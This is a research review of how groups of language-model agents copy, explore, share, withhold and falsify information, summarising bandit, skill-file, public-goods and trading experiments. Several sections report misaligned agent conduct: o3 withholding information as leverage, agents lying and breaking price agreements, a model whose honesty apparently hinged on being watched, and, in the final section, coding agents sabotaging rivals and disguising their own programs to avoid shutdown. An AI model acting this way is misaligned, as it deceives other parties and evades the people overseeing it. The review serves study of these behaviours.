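Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Scene*, call a similar problem the "symmetry trap". They gave two copies of a model eight targets to collect in ten steps. The agents chose at the same time without communicating, and if both chose the same target, neither got it. With identical instructions and no randomness in the model's output, the pair collected all eight targets in 0.7% of attempts. Adding randomness raised this to only 11–13%.

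Provably, no setting of the randomness can remove the problem. Two agents that choose among eight targets with the same probabilities must collide at least an eighth of the time. By the same reasoning, if the only options are to search or to watch, two such agents will make the same choice at least half the time.

Calling one agent "Leader" and the other "Follower" raised success to 99–100%, but only when the prompt told the agents to work out a division of labor from their roles. With a standard prompt and no randomness, labeled agents never finished the task. Asking each agent to predict the other was less effective, because the agents guessed correctly only about 30% of the time when they needed to choose different targets.

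Stronger models may sometimes avoid this problem. In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) told 13 models that they were playing one-round games against copies of themselves. Several smaller models came close to the worst possible result when the copies needed to choose different actions. Two commercial models, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna, did better than the equilibrium in nearly all the two-player games. Because of the cost, the researchers didn't test these two in larger teams, where most of the smaller models did poorly.

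Unlike the agents in these experiments, real coding agents rarely start at exactly the same moment, so a later agent may benefit from seeing that a peer is already searching.

Differences in experience can also lead members of a group to specialize. Leimar, Dall and colleagues (2022), in *Behavioural specialization and learning in social networks*, simulated groups of 99 animals with equal abilities, each learning from its own payoffs. The animals split into habitual producers and scroungers, most quickly when they learned fast and interacted with only a few neighbors. Copies of a model might specialize in the same way if each keeps its own notes from one task to the next, but copies that begin every task with the same memory lack this separate experience.

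## Do AI agents stop exploring when they can copy one another?

An agent that can see its peers' work might search less because it expects a peer to do the searching, which is strategic free-riding. It might also explore badly, by settling on the first good option it sees. Either habit narrows a group's search. A higher reward for searching would make a strategic free-rider search more, but it might not help a poor explorer, which would need a better way of deciding when to keep looking.

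Jha and colleagues studied agents that had separate rewards and could copy one another. They counted the tokens every agent used, so they could compare groups that had used the same total amount of computation. That total includes the tokens used to find an option, even if other agents then copied it.

They explain the need for this with the example of two students preparing for an exam. One studies alone for ten hours and scores 82%, but would have scored 80% after five. The other learns from a friend, stops after five hours, and scores 80%. The second student looks almost twice as efficient, even though both had learned the same amount after five hours.

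### Ten agents and 25 options

The first experiment is a bandit problem. Ten agents each choose among 25 options, called arms, for 100 rounds. Each arm has a fixed average payoff that the agents don't know, and each pull returns that average plus random noise. Most arms have low payoffs and a few have high ones. The average arm's payoff is about 1, while the best of 25 averages about 3.8. Any number of agents can pull the same arm without reducing its payoff.

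In each round, an agent can see which arm one peer pulled in the previous round and what that peer earned, and then it pulls an arm itself. Thinking, observing and pulling all use tokens from an allowance of 4,096 per round, and an agent that runs out before pulling an arm earns nothing. The design adapts the 2010 tournament, in which observing took a whole round.

Jha and colleagues first checked that a good learner could benefit from its peers in this setting. They used a standard rule, upper confidence bound (UCB), which adds a bonus to each arm's estimated payoff and picks the arm with the highest total. The bonus is larger for arms the agent has tried less often. The usual bonus is √(2 log T / N) for an arm tried N times out of T pulls. Suppose that after 20 pulls an agent estimates one arm's payoff at 1.4 from ten tries and another's at 1.0 from two tries. The bonuses are about 0.8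 and 1.7, which bring the totals to about 2.2 and 2.7, so the agent picks the second arm.

The social version uses the rule twice, first to choose whether to consult a peer and which one, and then to choose an arm. Over 100 rounds, each social learner earned 25.7 more than a solo learner, mainly because it found good arms sooner. The benefit persisted when payoffs changed every 25 rounds but weakened when they changed every 10.

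The researchers then ran groups of three language models, with and without the ability to observe peers. The models have 14 to 20 billion parameters and are far less capable than the best current ones. The table shows how their results changed when they could observe peers.

| Model | Total reward | Reward per round at matched cost | Reward per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | +1.5% | +0.14 | −30% |
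| Ministral-3-14B | +4.0% | +0.37 | −42% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | −20.7% | −1.24 | −52% |

GPT-OSS's loss of about half its reward per token is the only effect that is statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. With eight groups per condition, the experiment could easily have missed modest effects.

Lower reward per token also doesn't show that agents were free-riding on others' searching. Qwen and Ministral earned about as much with peers as without, and their reward per token fell mainly because they used more tokens. Unused tokens expired at the end of each round, so an agent trying only to maximize its reward had no reason to save them. The extra use is still a problem for whoever pays for the tokens.

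### Good copies and narrow search

The agents generally copied good arms. In 93% of the cases that allowed a comparison, the arm that a GPT-OSS agent pulled after learning about it from a peer was better than the best arm the agent had found itself. This figure may be high partly because the agents searched so little, since the best of only a few arms is easy to beat.

GPT-OSS groups that could observe peers quickly settled on far fewer arms than groups that couldn't. Qwen groups also used fewer arms for much of the run. As in Rogers' paradox, copying helped individual agents but led to fewer new discoveries.

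A narrower search doesn't always lower rewards in the short run. In a version with an effectively unlimited number of arms, all three models found fewer arms on their own when they could observe peers. GPT-OSS still earned an average of 0.82 more per round with peers, although with a standard error of 0.47, this could be chance. The gain almost disappeared when payoffs changed every 25 rounds.

Qwen agents also sometimes ran out of tokens while deciding whether to observe peers and whom to observe. They pulled an arm in 98% of rounds when they worked alone, but in only 81% when they could observe peers.

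Jha and colleagues tried to fix each problem separately, making the same changes for solo and social groups. To stop agents from running out of tokens, they reserved half of the allowance for pulling an arm. As a result, the share of rounds in which Qwen's social agents pulled an arm rose by about 20 percentage points. To widen the search, they blocked observation on a random 15% of turns and made the agent pull an arm it had neither tried nor seen, if any remained. GPT-OSS's social groups then used a wider range of arms.

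Neither change made social agents reliably better than solo ones. With reserved tokens, Qwen and Ministral did slightly better with peers than without, but GPT-OSS still did worse. Forced search raised the reward per round by about 1.0 for Ministral's solo agents but only 0.3 for its social agents, possibly because it also made the social agents miss more pulls. The researchers conclude that agents must also be able to weigh what they learn from peers against what they find themselves.

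The agents may have stopped looking for better arms once they had seen a good one, which is a likelier explanation for these results than strategic free-riding. Strategic free-riding explains them poorly because any agent could have ignored its peers and earned as much as a solo agent, as in Rogers' model. A self-interested agent that understood the game shouldn't settle for less, and a good one should earn more, as the UCB learner did. None of the language models clearly earned more, and GPT-OSS may have earned less.

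### Copying and revising skill files

In the bandit problem, agents could find arms but not improve them. Jha and colleagues next let agents revise their own skill files and copy their peers' files. The tasks came from IFBench, a benchmark in which each answer must meet several requirements that a program can check.

Each group had five agents that started with the same skill file. In each of 49 rounds, an agent could revise a file, test one on 100 training examples, copy the file that a peer had last used, or leave its collection unchanged. It then chose a file to use on a task and earned a reward only for its own answer. The researchers measured accuracy on 200 other examples, counting an answer as correct only if it met every requirement.

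They used two larger models, GPT-OSS-120B and GLM-5.3-Flash. In earlier checks, each model had improved skill files while working alone, and its revisions had raised accuracy by about six percentage points. The table compares groups whose members could copy one another with groups of solo learners.

| Result | GPT-OSS-120B | GLM-5.3-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds spent observing a peer | 36% | 8% |
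| Change in accuracy at matched cost | +0.1 points | +1.0 points |
| Change in average accuracy during learning | +0.2 points | +1.3 points |
| Change in final accuracy | −0.6 points | +1.0 points |
| Independent lineages at the end, solo | 4.8 | 5 |
| Independent lineages at the end, with copying | 1 | 2.3 |

Neither model was clearly more accurate at matched cost. GPT-OSS copied often and revised less, and it used about a third fewer tokens for learning with no clear loss of accuracy. Part of this saving comes from the experiment's design, because an agent had to test every new revision on 100 examples, while a copied file came with a score. GLM copied less often, and mostly in early rounds. It reached good accuracy sooner than its solo groups, which had nearly caught up by the end.

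Agents built on one another's work. By the last round, 83% of the files GPT-OSS agents were using, and 57% of those GLM agents were using, had been revised by one agent, copied by another, and then revised again.

However, these chains began from very few discoveries. A lineage is all the files descended from one first revision of the original file. Five agents working alone usually finished with five lineages, one each. When GPT-OSS agents could copy one another, all five finished with files from a single lineage.

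This loss of variety did not clearly reduce accuracy within 49 rounds. It could matter more over a longer period, or if the surviving lineage began with a flaw that the training examples didn't expose.

### When to copy, and from whom

GLM copied mostly in early rounds and learned faster than solo agents, which suggested that early copying might be best. To test this, Jha and colleagues gave every agent exactly four observations. Some agents made all four in the first ten rounds, while others made one in each quarter of the run.

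Spreading out the observations worked better. GLM's final accuracy was 2.4 points higher than with early copying and 3 points higher than with solo learning. GPT-OSS's was 1.2 points higher than with early copying, but that difference could be due to chance. These comparisons match groups by number of rounds, not by cost.

Agents that copied early often found nothing new, because their peers had not had enough time to discover anything. With early copying, 79% of the files that GLM agents copied differed from the original, compared with 96% when the observations were spread out.

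Simple rules for copying also saved computation. One rule used UCB to decide whether to revise a file or copy a particular peer, and another chose at random. Both used 76–78% fewer learning tokens than a standard program for solo skill improvement and ended within about one percentage point of its accuracy. UCB had no clear advantage over random choice, possibly because copying had left the peers with almost identical scores.

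The language models didn't seem to choose their sources carefully either. Both models mostly observed the peers at the top of the list, even though those peers scored no better on average. The list was always in the same order, so the researchers couldn't tell whether the agents favored those positions or those particular peers.

Better access can be mistaken for better learning. In a further experiment, agents scheduled jobs using ready-made skill files, and those that could observe peers did better. But copying was the only way to get the better files, and most of the difference disappeared when solo agents could also get all eight files.

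### Sixteen agents that start in the same place

An observation network describes which agents can see which others' actions. In 2012, Winter Mason and Duncan Watts tested how such networks affect groups of 16 people searching a map for the highest payoff. Each person could see the choices and payoffs of three others. Groups did better when the network had shorter paths, which let discoveries reach everyone in fewer steps.

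*Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments* (He, Kuhlman and Deng, 2026) repeated the test with 16 copies of GPT-OSS-120B. Each game lasted 15 rounds on a grid of 101 by 101 points, with a maximum payoff of 100. The study used the original eight networks and compared the language model with two programs that used statistical search rules.

The copies chose the center of the grid in 7,677 of 7,680 first choices, so they wasted most of their first round. When the researchers added one sentence telling agents to choose their first point at random, the average payoff rose by 9.4 points. The choice of network changed the average payoff by less than 3 points. Shorter network paths helped the agents with random starts but had no clear effect on those that all started at the center.

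| Group | Share of choices close to a neighbor's last choice | Games in which the group found a payoff of 99 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Language model, usual start | 77% | 25–54% |
| Language model, random start | 86% | 62–76% |
| Statistical search programs | 74–75% | 91–99% |
| People in the original experiment | 54% | Not comparable |

The ranges in the last column cover maps of different difficulty. The figures for people are not comparable because they searched different maps.

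The statistical programs copied about as often as the language model but found the peak much more reliably, so frequent copying alone can't explain the language model's results. The programs seem to have been better at choosing what to copy. The correlation between how much an agent copied and how much it earned was almost 0.9 for the programs, but only 0.25 for the language model with its usual start. However, any choice near a neighbor's last one counted as copying, even when an agent was staying at a peak that both had found, so the correlation partly reflects success in finding a peak.

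The shared starting point can't result from copying, since the agents had nothing to observe before the first round. It is another case of identical agents making the same choice. The experiment also had no groups without neighbors, so it can't show whether seeing others made agents search less.

### Settling on one peer too early

Agents also have to explore when they decide which peer to rely on. In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?*, Choi, Li and colleagues (2026) had an agent assign each of 50 arithmetic questions to one of two peers. One peer answered correctly 60% of the time and the other 50%. The agent didn't know these rates, but before each choice it saw how often it had used each peer and how well each had done.

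The researchers ran the test 30 times with each of Qwen2.5-7B, GPT-4 and GPT-5. In most runs, the agent settled on one peer within the first few rounds and used it almost exclusively from then on. Sometimes this was the worse peer. UCB usually favored the better peer while still trying the other.

The mistake was not very serious in this test, because an agent that always used the worse peer would lose only five correct answers out of 50 on average. Fifty questions are also too few to identify the better peer reliably. Even if an agent divided the questions equally, the worse peer would get more right about one time in five. It is more worrying that agents stopped gathering evidence so early, because the same habit would do more harm if the peers differed more or the task were longer.

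The agent in this test had no one else to learn about the peers from, so it couldn't have been free-riding on another's exploration. In later experiments with groups of agents, Choi and colleagues found that telling agents to balance exploration with using what they knew often worked worse than choosing peers at random. An explicit rule that gave less familiar peers a bonus improved the results. GPT-5 is no longer a leading model, and newer ones may explore better.

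### Pooling a search for software flaws

Sharing information doesn't always narrow a search. Anthropic gave 45 agents a shared forum and asked them to find security flaws in 15 open-source projects. The agents reviewed one another's findings, and a separate agent decided whether each flaw was valid and new. For comparison, the researchers assigned independent agents parts of the code to search for flaws.

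Using Claude Mythos Preview, the group found 266 flaws with 27 million tokens (about ten per million), while the independent agents found 21 with 6.5 million (about three per million). But roughly half of the group's flaws were outside the core code where the independent agents had to look. Counting only flaws in the core code lowers the group's rate to about five per million tokens, and Anthropic considers the two methods comparable on that measure.

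The group missed nine of the 21 flaws that the independent agents found, despite using four times as many tokens. The group gained mainly by choosing where to look. Its agents also built their own tools and specialized in particular kinds of flaw, and they kept finding new flaws at a roughly constant rate.

This task differs from the bandit problem in ways that favor a wide search. The software contained many flaws, and reporting one that a peer had already found added nothing, whereas in the bandit problem any number of agents could benefit from the same arm. The agents also shared a goal, so they had little reason to free-ride. The comparison can't isolate the effect of sharing, because the group could choose where to search as well as communicate.

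### Do language models free-ride on purpose?

Public-goods games test more directly whether models take advantage of others, although they measure withholding contributions rather than scrounging. Early studies suggested that models contribute less when they reason before answering. In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025), models played a one-round game in groups of four. Each point contributed returned half a point to every member, so the contributor lost half a point while the group gained one overall. The table shows how often models contributed in 100 trials.

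| Developer | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (GPT-4o and o1) | 96 | 20 |
| Google (Gemini 2.0 Flash and its Thinking version) | 100 | 2 |
| DeepSeek (V3 and R1) | 23 | 0 |
| Anthropic (Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with and without extended thinking) | 99 | 93 |

In repeated games, o1 earned more than the GPT-4o players in its group by contributing less, but all-o1 groups earned less than a fifth as much as all-GPT-4o groups.

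*Corrupted by Reasoning* reports a similar difference from a repeated game with seven players, who could also join a group that rewarded and punished its members. A player counted as a free-rider in any round in which it contributed a quarter or less of its tokens. The free-riding rate was 69% for o1-mini and 51% for o1-preview, compared with zero for four conventional models. For o3-mini, another reasoning model, the rate ranged from zero to 30%, depending on how much the model reasoned.

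All of these models are now old, and newer results don't show a simple link between reasoning and free-riding. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) told models to maximize their own points in four games, including a three-player public-goods game. The newer models almost always made the selfish choice, whether or not they were reasoning models. Even GPT-4o withheld its contribution about 80% of the time, although each contributed point again returned half a point to every player. The instruction to maximize its own points may explain the change, but so may the instruction to reason step by step.

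Reasoning can also make models cooperate more when cooperating is in their interest. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026) found that Claude 4.6 Sonnet, Gemini 3 and GPT 5.2 responded more strongly to a partner's strategy than non-reasoning models did. In a game where cooperating was always a player's best choice, the reasoning models cooperated every time, while the non-reasoning models did not. Reasoning may therefore make models follow incentives more closely rather than make them selfish in general.

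A model's developer seems to matter more for cooperation than its reasoning ability. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) reports that, across 25 models, cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. In the last round, when a partner could no longer retaliate, Gemini 3 Pro stopped cooperating completely, but Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time. Teo's summary that models stop cooperating in the final round is therefore too general.

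Models may cooperate with partners when told those partners are similar to them. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026), six of nine models always defected in a one-round prisoner's dilemma when told their partner was 0% similar, and always cooperated when told it was 100% similar. Cooperation was much harder to achieve in a public-goods game with more than two players. A large group of copies might therefore free-ride on one another even if two copies would cooperate.

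### Contributing when it doesn't pay

Some current models make the opposite mistake and contribute when they have nothing to gain. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026), six players could contribute to a common pool over ten rounds. Each began with 40 units, and the group needed to collect 120. If it fell short, the players lost their remaining units with a probability that the researchers varied from zero to one.

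When that probability is zero, a player can only lose by contributing, yet four of the five models contributed. Most models contributed less in this case when told that only their own payoff mattered. Several models could identify which strategy would earn more at a given level of risk, but they kept contributing about the same amount. In another test, scripted partners always contributed nothing, so the group couldn't reach its target. No model chose the best response, which was to contribute nothing as well.

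Huynh and colleagues tested fairly recent models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. Their results show that a model can understand an incentive without acting on it. We therefore can't infer that an agent will free-ride just because it would gain by doing so, or that an agent that searches too little must have calculated that it would gain from searching less.

### Free-riding or poor exploration?

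The evidence that agents explore poorly is stronger than the evidence that they strategically leave the search to others. Agents settled on one peer too early when they had nobody to free-ride on, and copies of a model all started at the same point before they could see one another. In the bandit problem, agents did search less when they had access to peers, which fits the basic prediction about scrounging. But they didn't get the higher rewards that well-judged scrounging should have brought.

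GPT-OSS's behavior with skill files looks more like successful scrounging, since it replaced many of its own revisions with copies and was about as accurate. But it had little need to save tokens, since its solo agents used only about 13% of their allowance on average and could have searched more. The results don't show whether the agents copied because they expected their peers to keep searching or because a file with a high score was an easy choice.

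Evidence of strategy would have to come from the agents' reasons or from how they respond when incentives change. Yadav and colleagues examined 8,807 private notes that agents wrote before acting. Some agents that withheld information described it as a bargaining advantage, and OpenAI's o3 used terms such as "leverage" and "negotiate" 373 times. The reasons in these notes may be justifications for the agents' choices rather than causes of them, but the notes are more informative than the choices alone.

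An experiment could test whether agents stop searching because they expect to copy others. It would show two groups of agents the same past results and tell only one group that its peers had stopped searching. Strategic free-riders in that group should search more, because they could no longer expect new discoveries to copy. Agents that had settled for a good option would probably not change their behavior.

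## Do AI agents share, withhold or falsify what they know?

An agent that discovers something can post it, keep it to itself or post something false. Eichhorn and colleagues studied sharing in a setting where it should be easiest. They gave each of five copies of a model eight hidden mathematical functions, each turning six input numbers into one output. An agent could test a limited number of inputs per function, then had to write a program to predict the outputs for new inputs. Agents worked in private workspaces, and each agent's score depended only on its own predictions. Perfect predictions scored 1, and always answering zero scored about 0.5.

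In some runs, the instructions included an extra sentence saying a shared message board was available. They didn't mention other agents or ask anyone to post. In the main comparison, all five agents had the same eight functions and could test eight inputs for each, so a group that pooled its results would have up to 40 per function. The table shows averages for 13 models over ten runs with the board and ten without.

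| Model | Score without the board | Messages per group | Change in score with the board |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.68 | 35 | +0.10 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 0.63 | 29 | +0.31 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.65 | 28 | +0.11 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.58 | 8 | 0.00 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.58 | 7 | +0.02 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.60 | 7 | +0.01 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.62 | 5 | +0.01 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.62 | 5 | −0.01 |
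| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.50 | 1 | +0.02 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.50 | 0 | +0.01 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.44 | 0 | +0.01 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.53 | 0 | −0.02 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.58 | 0 | 0.00 |

Nine of the 13 models posted, although nobody had told them to. Models that did better alone tended to post more. Only three models gained much from the board. Argon gained the most; its score rose from 0.629 to 0.943. On a single function, that would mean cutting the average squared error from about 0.59 to 0.06.

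Argon may have done so well because its agents organized the search before they had used up their tests. In one run, an agent asked its peers to wait to test until it had its first results. They did, and then tested complementary inputs. Astra agents with the same functions first shared results when they had only one test left per function, which was too late to plan the search together. This explanation is based on the researchers' close reading of a few runs and on GPT-6 Astra's labels for each message's purpose.

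### When agents turned to one another

Theories of social learning predict that individuals rely more on others when learning alone is hard and when others face the same problem. To test this, Eichhorn and colleagues varied the number of tests and the number of functions that agents had in common. They used Fable and the four OpenAI models.

Luna never posted. The other four posted more on average when their tasks overlapped, but the effect was statistically clear only for Astra and, at some test limits, for Sol. With 16 tests per function, Sol groups posted about 3.5 messages before any member had read a peer's message, whether or not their tasks overlapped. After that, they posted 7.7 more if they shared no functions and 31.8 more if they shared all eight. The agents seem to have kept posting once they learned that their peers could offer something useful in return. One Sol agent in a run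 with no overlap answered a proposal to pool data by pointing out that their values didn't match, and never posted again.

Terra and Fable posted more when they had few tests, as the theory predicts, but Sol and Astra posted most with eight or 16. With 32 tests, the benefit of the board largely disappeared, and some agents decided that their own data would be enough.

With only four tests per function, Sol and Astra should have had a lot to gain from pooling their data. They often asked for general advice instead, and rarely found out they were working on the same functions. They didn't appear to want to keep their data secret, but they didn't ask the questions that would have led them to share it.

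### Unread reports and refused requests

In most of their runs, Fable agents looked at an empty board, solved the functions alone and posted a summary when they had finished. When all the functions were the same and agents had 16 or 32 tests for each, no peer read any of these summaries. The agents had no head start to protect by posting late, and they appear to have used the board just to report finished work.

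The researchers also removed the board and left a file in a shared folder that the instructions didn't mention. In the file, a fictitious "Agent 006" asked others to post their data. Sol and Astra agents wrote messages in the folder in every run with four or eight tests per function. Luna agents wrote none, although 149 of 150 came across the request. When the researchers left the folder empty, no agent tried to communicate.

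Some agents explained why they declined. Fable agents said the request was irrelevant to their task, possibly untrustworthy or against the limit on tests. Other agents thought sharing wouldn't help their own score. None of these reasons involves losing an advantage to a copier, and it was sensible to distrust a stranger's request for data. A Terra agent planned to share its data but finished without doing so.

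Under the theory, the agents in this study had no reason to hide anything. Posting carried no penalty, peers didn't compete, and an agent lost nothing when others used its data. Agents also gained nothing by leaving the search to others, since unused tests had no value. The study therefore shows that some models share when sharing does them no harm. They might behave differently if only the best of the five programs earned a reward, or if the groups mixed models from different companies.

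*TerraLingua* (2026) describes a simulated world where agents need scarce energy to survive and have limited lifespans, but can write texts that outlast them for others to read and build on. The agents developed cooperative norms and a division of labor, so competition for resources doesn't necessarily stop agents from leaving information for others. However, an agent loses less by writing down a rule for the group than by telling its rivals where to find food.

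### Withholding from teammates

Yadav and colleagues found that agents withheld information even when told to cooperate and maximize the group's revenue. Ten copies of a model worked for 20 rounds on tasks that each needed four of 100 pieces of information. A public directory showed which agents held each piece. Agents could request and send pieces freely, and a sender kept its own copy. Agents that always asked for what they needed, answered every request and submitted finished tasks immediately would complete about 204 tasks.

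To separate unwillingness from inability, the researchers ran versions in which the system automatically made every request or answered every request. The table shows tasks completed as a percentage of that maximum for five of the eight models.

| Model | Agents request and answer | Automatic requests | Automatic answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 17% | 15% | 95% |
| OpenAI o3-mini | 50% | 17% | 92% |
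| GPT-5 mini | 39% | 19% | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 91% | 80% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 99% | 89% |

The three OpenAI models did nearly perfectly when the system answered for them, so the only part of the task they failed at was supplying one another with information. The o3 agents seem to have withheld it deliberately, since about 39% of their private notes contained explicit plans to withhold information or use it as leverage, compared with none for Sonnet 4 and Gemini.

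The evidence that o3-mini withholds information is weaker. Its agents answered 95% of requests when they made the requests themselves, so they don't seem unwilling to share. Automatic requests went to every agent that held a missing piece of information, in every round, and o3-mini may have handled so many messages poorly.

When the researchers paid a sender a tenth of a task's value for each piece of information it shared, o3's output nearly tripled, to about half of the maximum. Agents guarding their information from a real threat would probably have needed a larger payment.

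Another test removed the display of other agents' revenue, along with public messages and the agents' memory of their own notes. Output rose by 22% for o3 and 49% for GPT-5 mini but fell by 15% for Sonnet 4. Seeing how much others earned may have led some agents to treat teammates as rivals, but any of the three changes could explain the result. The test also can't show whether agents withheld information because others were watching them, since it changed only what agents could see of others.

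The agents in Anthropic's experiment on group decisions also had no reason to hide what they knew. Groups of four chose between two options, such as two candidates for a job. The facts they all knew favored the wrong option, while the facts only one agent knew favored the right one. Groups of Claude Mythos 5 agents chose correctly in about 85% of 400 episodes. Groups of the other models did so in 17% to 36%, although a single agent with all the facts almost always chose correctly.

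For comparison, four agents voting at random would give the right option at least three votes 31% of the time. Most models therefore gained little or nothing from discussion, and some did worse than chance. Stronger models did better, which suggests that the failures came from poor judgment rather than from withholding information.

### Traders with something to lose

A trader can profit from keeping a fact secret, because other traders who learn it can take the profit. Galanis (2026), in *Information Aggregation with AI Agents*, had groups of three agents bet on a yes-or-no question, such as whether a company's profits would exceed a certain amount. The answer depended on three facts, and no agent knew all of them. The agents took turns trading, one per round, for three, six or nine rounds. In half the market designs, they could post a public comment with each trade. Each agent also wrote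 a private note that only it would see later.

An agent that plans to trade again loses profit if it announces what it knows and others act on the information first. It loses nothing by being honest when it makes its last trade, so an agent that was hiding information from its competitors should say little at first and more at the end.

In 99% of the markets, the agents' public comments were on average shorter than their private notes, which Galanis calls information hoarding. The comments also differed from the notes in content. The same agent wrote both in the same round, so this is a rare comparison of what agents write for an audience and for themselves. But the two texts had different purposes, and a note that explains a trade may well be longer than a public announcement even if the agent has nothing to hide.

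A second test comes closer to measuring deception. Galanis had another AI model judge how much each comment revealed about what the agent knew. Agents revealed little in the opening rounds and more in rounds 3, 6 and 9. This probably wasn't a plan to stay quiet until honesty could no longer hurt their later trades. In nine-round markets, agents opened up in rounds 3 and 6, when they still had trades to make, and then became secretive again. Those who traded first or second didn't become more open at their own last trade. In three-round markets, each agent traded only once, so it could have been honest from the start without hurting a later trade.

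Telling agents to maximize their profits over all future rounds didn't change how they communicated. Telling them how earlier markets had turned out widened the gap between comments and notes and increased deception. The agents thus behaved as if they knew that traders keep secrets but didn't know when doing so is profitable.

Allowing comments didn't make the final prices more accurate. In the hardest version, each agent knew two of the three facts, so any two honest agents could have worked out the answer together, but the typical market was no more accurate than a coin toss. Most of the study's markets used fairly weak models, including GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 4.5. Stronger models from early 2026 did better in the easier versions but not in the hardest.

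### False declarations

Language models readily lie in games that reward lying. *AI Agent Behavioral Science* (2025), a survey, describes agents that claimed false identities to eliminate rivals in Werewolf, a party game in which some players must hide their role. Such games show that models can lie, but not whether they would lie when the rules don't call for it.

In *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?*, Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues (2026) ran a simulation with 20 agents using GPT-5 mini. The agents built up industry and military strength for up to 40 turns and could attack their neighbors to seize industry. Polluting industry and weapons used up a shared natural resource, and everyone lost if it ran out. The instructions falsely said that agents could restore it. In most of the main runs, agents could announce each turn whether they would attack on the next turn, and whom.

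The researchers compared about 18,700 announcements with what the agents then did. When agents had no instructions about lying, 44% of their announcements were false, and 65% were false when they were told they could lie. Most false announcements were bluffs, in which an agent threatened a neighbor and then attacked nobody, or diversions, in which it named one target and attacked another. Only 0.4% to 2% of announcements were promises of peace followed by an attack.

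A false announcement isn't always a lie. Agents announced attacks a full turn ahead, and an honest agent might have changed its plans because the target had become stronger or another neighbor weaker. It would still have counted as a liar. But changes of plan don't easily explain why the rate rose by 21 percentage points when the instructions allowed lying. Most of that increase came from diversions, which doubled from 17% to 34%. At least some of these were probably deliberate, but the 44% is harder to interpret.

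The announcements improved the group's chances of survival even though many were false. The shared resource ran out in 40% of runs without announcements and 7% of runs with them. But the survival rate of individual agents fell from 65% to 35%.

Agents made announcements only for their neighbors to read, so a deliberate lie was an attempt to mislead those neighbors. But these lies were about the agents' plans and didn't protect anything the agents had found. The study also found that attacks almost tripled when agents could see their neighbors' resources, so being visible can harm an agent. Agents couldn't hide their resources, so we can't tell whether they would have.

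In some runs, agents received a summary of how often each neighbor's announcements had been true. They told about as many lies with the summary as without it, but broke fewer promises of peace. A visible record may therefore discourage the most blatant lies, although these were already rare.

### Broken agreements

Business simulations give agents a clearer reason to mislead one another. In July 2026, Andon Labs had Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 run competing vending machines for a simulated year and email one another under pseudonyms. According to Reece's (2026) summary of a TechCrunch report, Sol proposed that nobody sell drinks for less than $2.15 a bottle, the others agreed, and Sol then cut its own price to $2.14. Vending Times reports that Opus 5 broke 11 agreements, Sol two and Kimi one. Opus 5 ended with the highest average balance, $11,182, but a contest between three models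 can't show whether it earned more because it broke agreements.

Sol's proposal benefits Sol only if others act on it, like a drongo's false alarm. Nobody was trying to copy Sol's ideas, so Sol was deceiving others to gain an advantage rather than to protect one.

Rivals can also gain by telling one another the truth. When Anthropic gave its competing sellers a private channel, they began colluding almost immediately and had agreed on minimum prices by the third round. One seller explained that they all paid the same wholesale price, so a price war would only hurt everyone's profits.

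An agent's honesty may depend on who it thinks is watching. *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench*, Andon Labs' own account of its simulation, suggests that Claude Opus 4.8 avoided deception because it feared the consequences. It once rejected a plan to raise prices with a competitor because the plan was "risky and probably against the rules", and it also considered what punishments the simulation might contain. The older Claude Sonnet 4.5 had given ethical reasons for similar choices. If Opus 4.8's stated reasons are its real ones, it was concerned about whoever ran the simulation, not about competitors, and it might behave less honestly where it expects no one to check.

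### Noticing who lies

Whether an agent benefits from lying depends on how well others detect it. Anthropic tested detection with agents that made 10 to 15 decisions, such as which route to take, based on reports from four scouts. The scouts followed scripts, and one lied at a fixed rate. Each scout saw only part of the situation, but the parts overlapped, so a false report would eventually contradict honest ones. The researchers didn't warn the agents that a scout might be unreliable.

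As the bad scout lied more often, Mythos 5 kept choosing the right route about 85% of the time, while the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62%. Newer models generally did better in all the scenarios. Even if the bad scout had always lied, about three-quarters of the reports would have been true, so it wasn't absurd to trust every scout. An agent could do better by working out which scout to ignore, much as Siberian jays respond less to warnings from birds outside their group.

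The lies were scripted, so the experiment did not test when agents choose to lie. The results suggest that a liar would gain more among weaker models than stronger ones. Lies were also easier to detect than they might be elsewhere, because the scouts kept the same identities throughout. If agents could change their names, as anonymous accounts can, a listener would have to judge each new name from scratch.

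### Three agents with incompatible orders

Anthropic told three coding agents to translate one program into different languages. Only one version could run in the end, so the agents had something to protect from one another, though none knew at first that the others existed. The researchers ran 120 episodes for each model and watched the agents for four hours.

With every model, agents soon began to sabotage their rivals, for example by locking their accounts or running scripts that repeatedly shut down their programs. Some disguised their own programs so that rivals wouldn't recognize and remove them.

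Agents in this experiment hid because rivals were searching the shared machine for programs to shut down. These rivals were more like predators than scroungers, because they were trying to eliminate the other versions and had no use for a copy. A scrounger tries to take the find for itself and has no reason to destroy it. Hiding from a predator makes sense even if what the predator finds is worthless to it. The experiment therefore supports only the general idea that agents conceal things from observers who can harm them.

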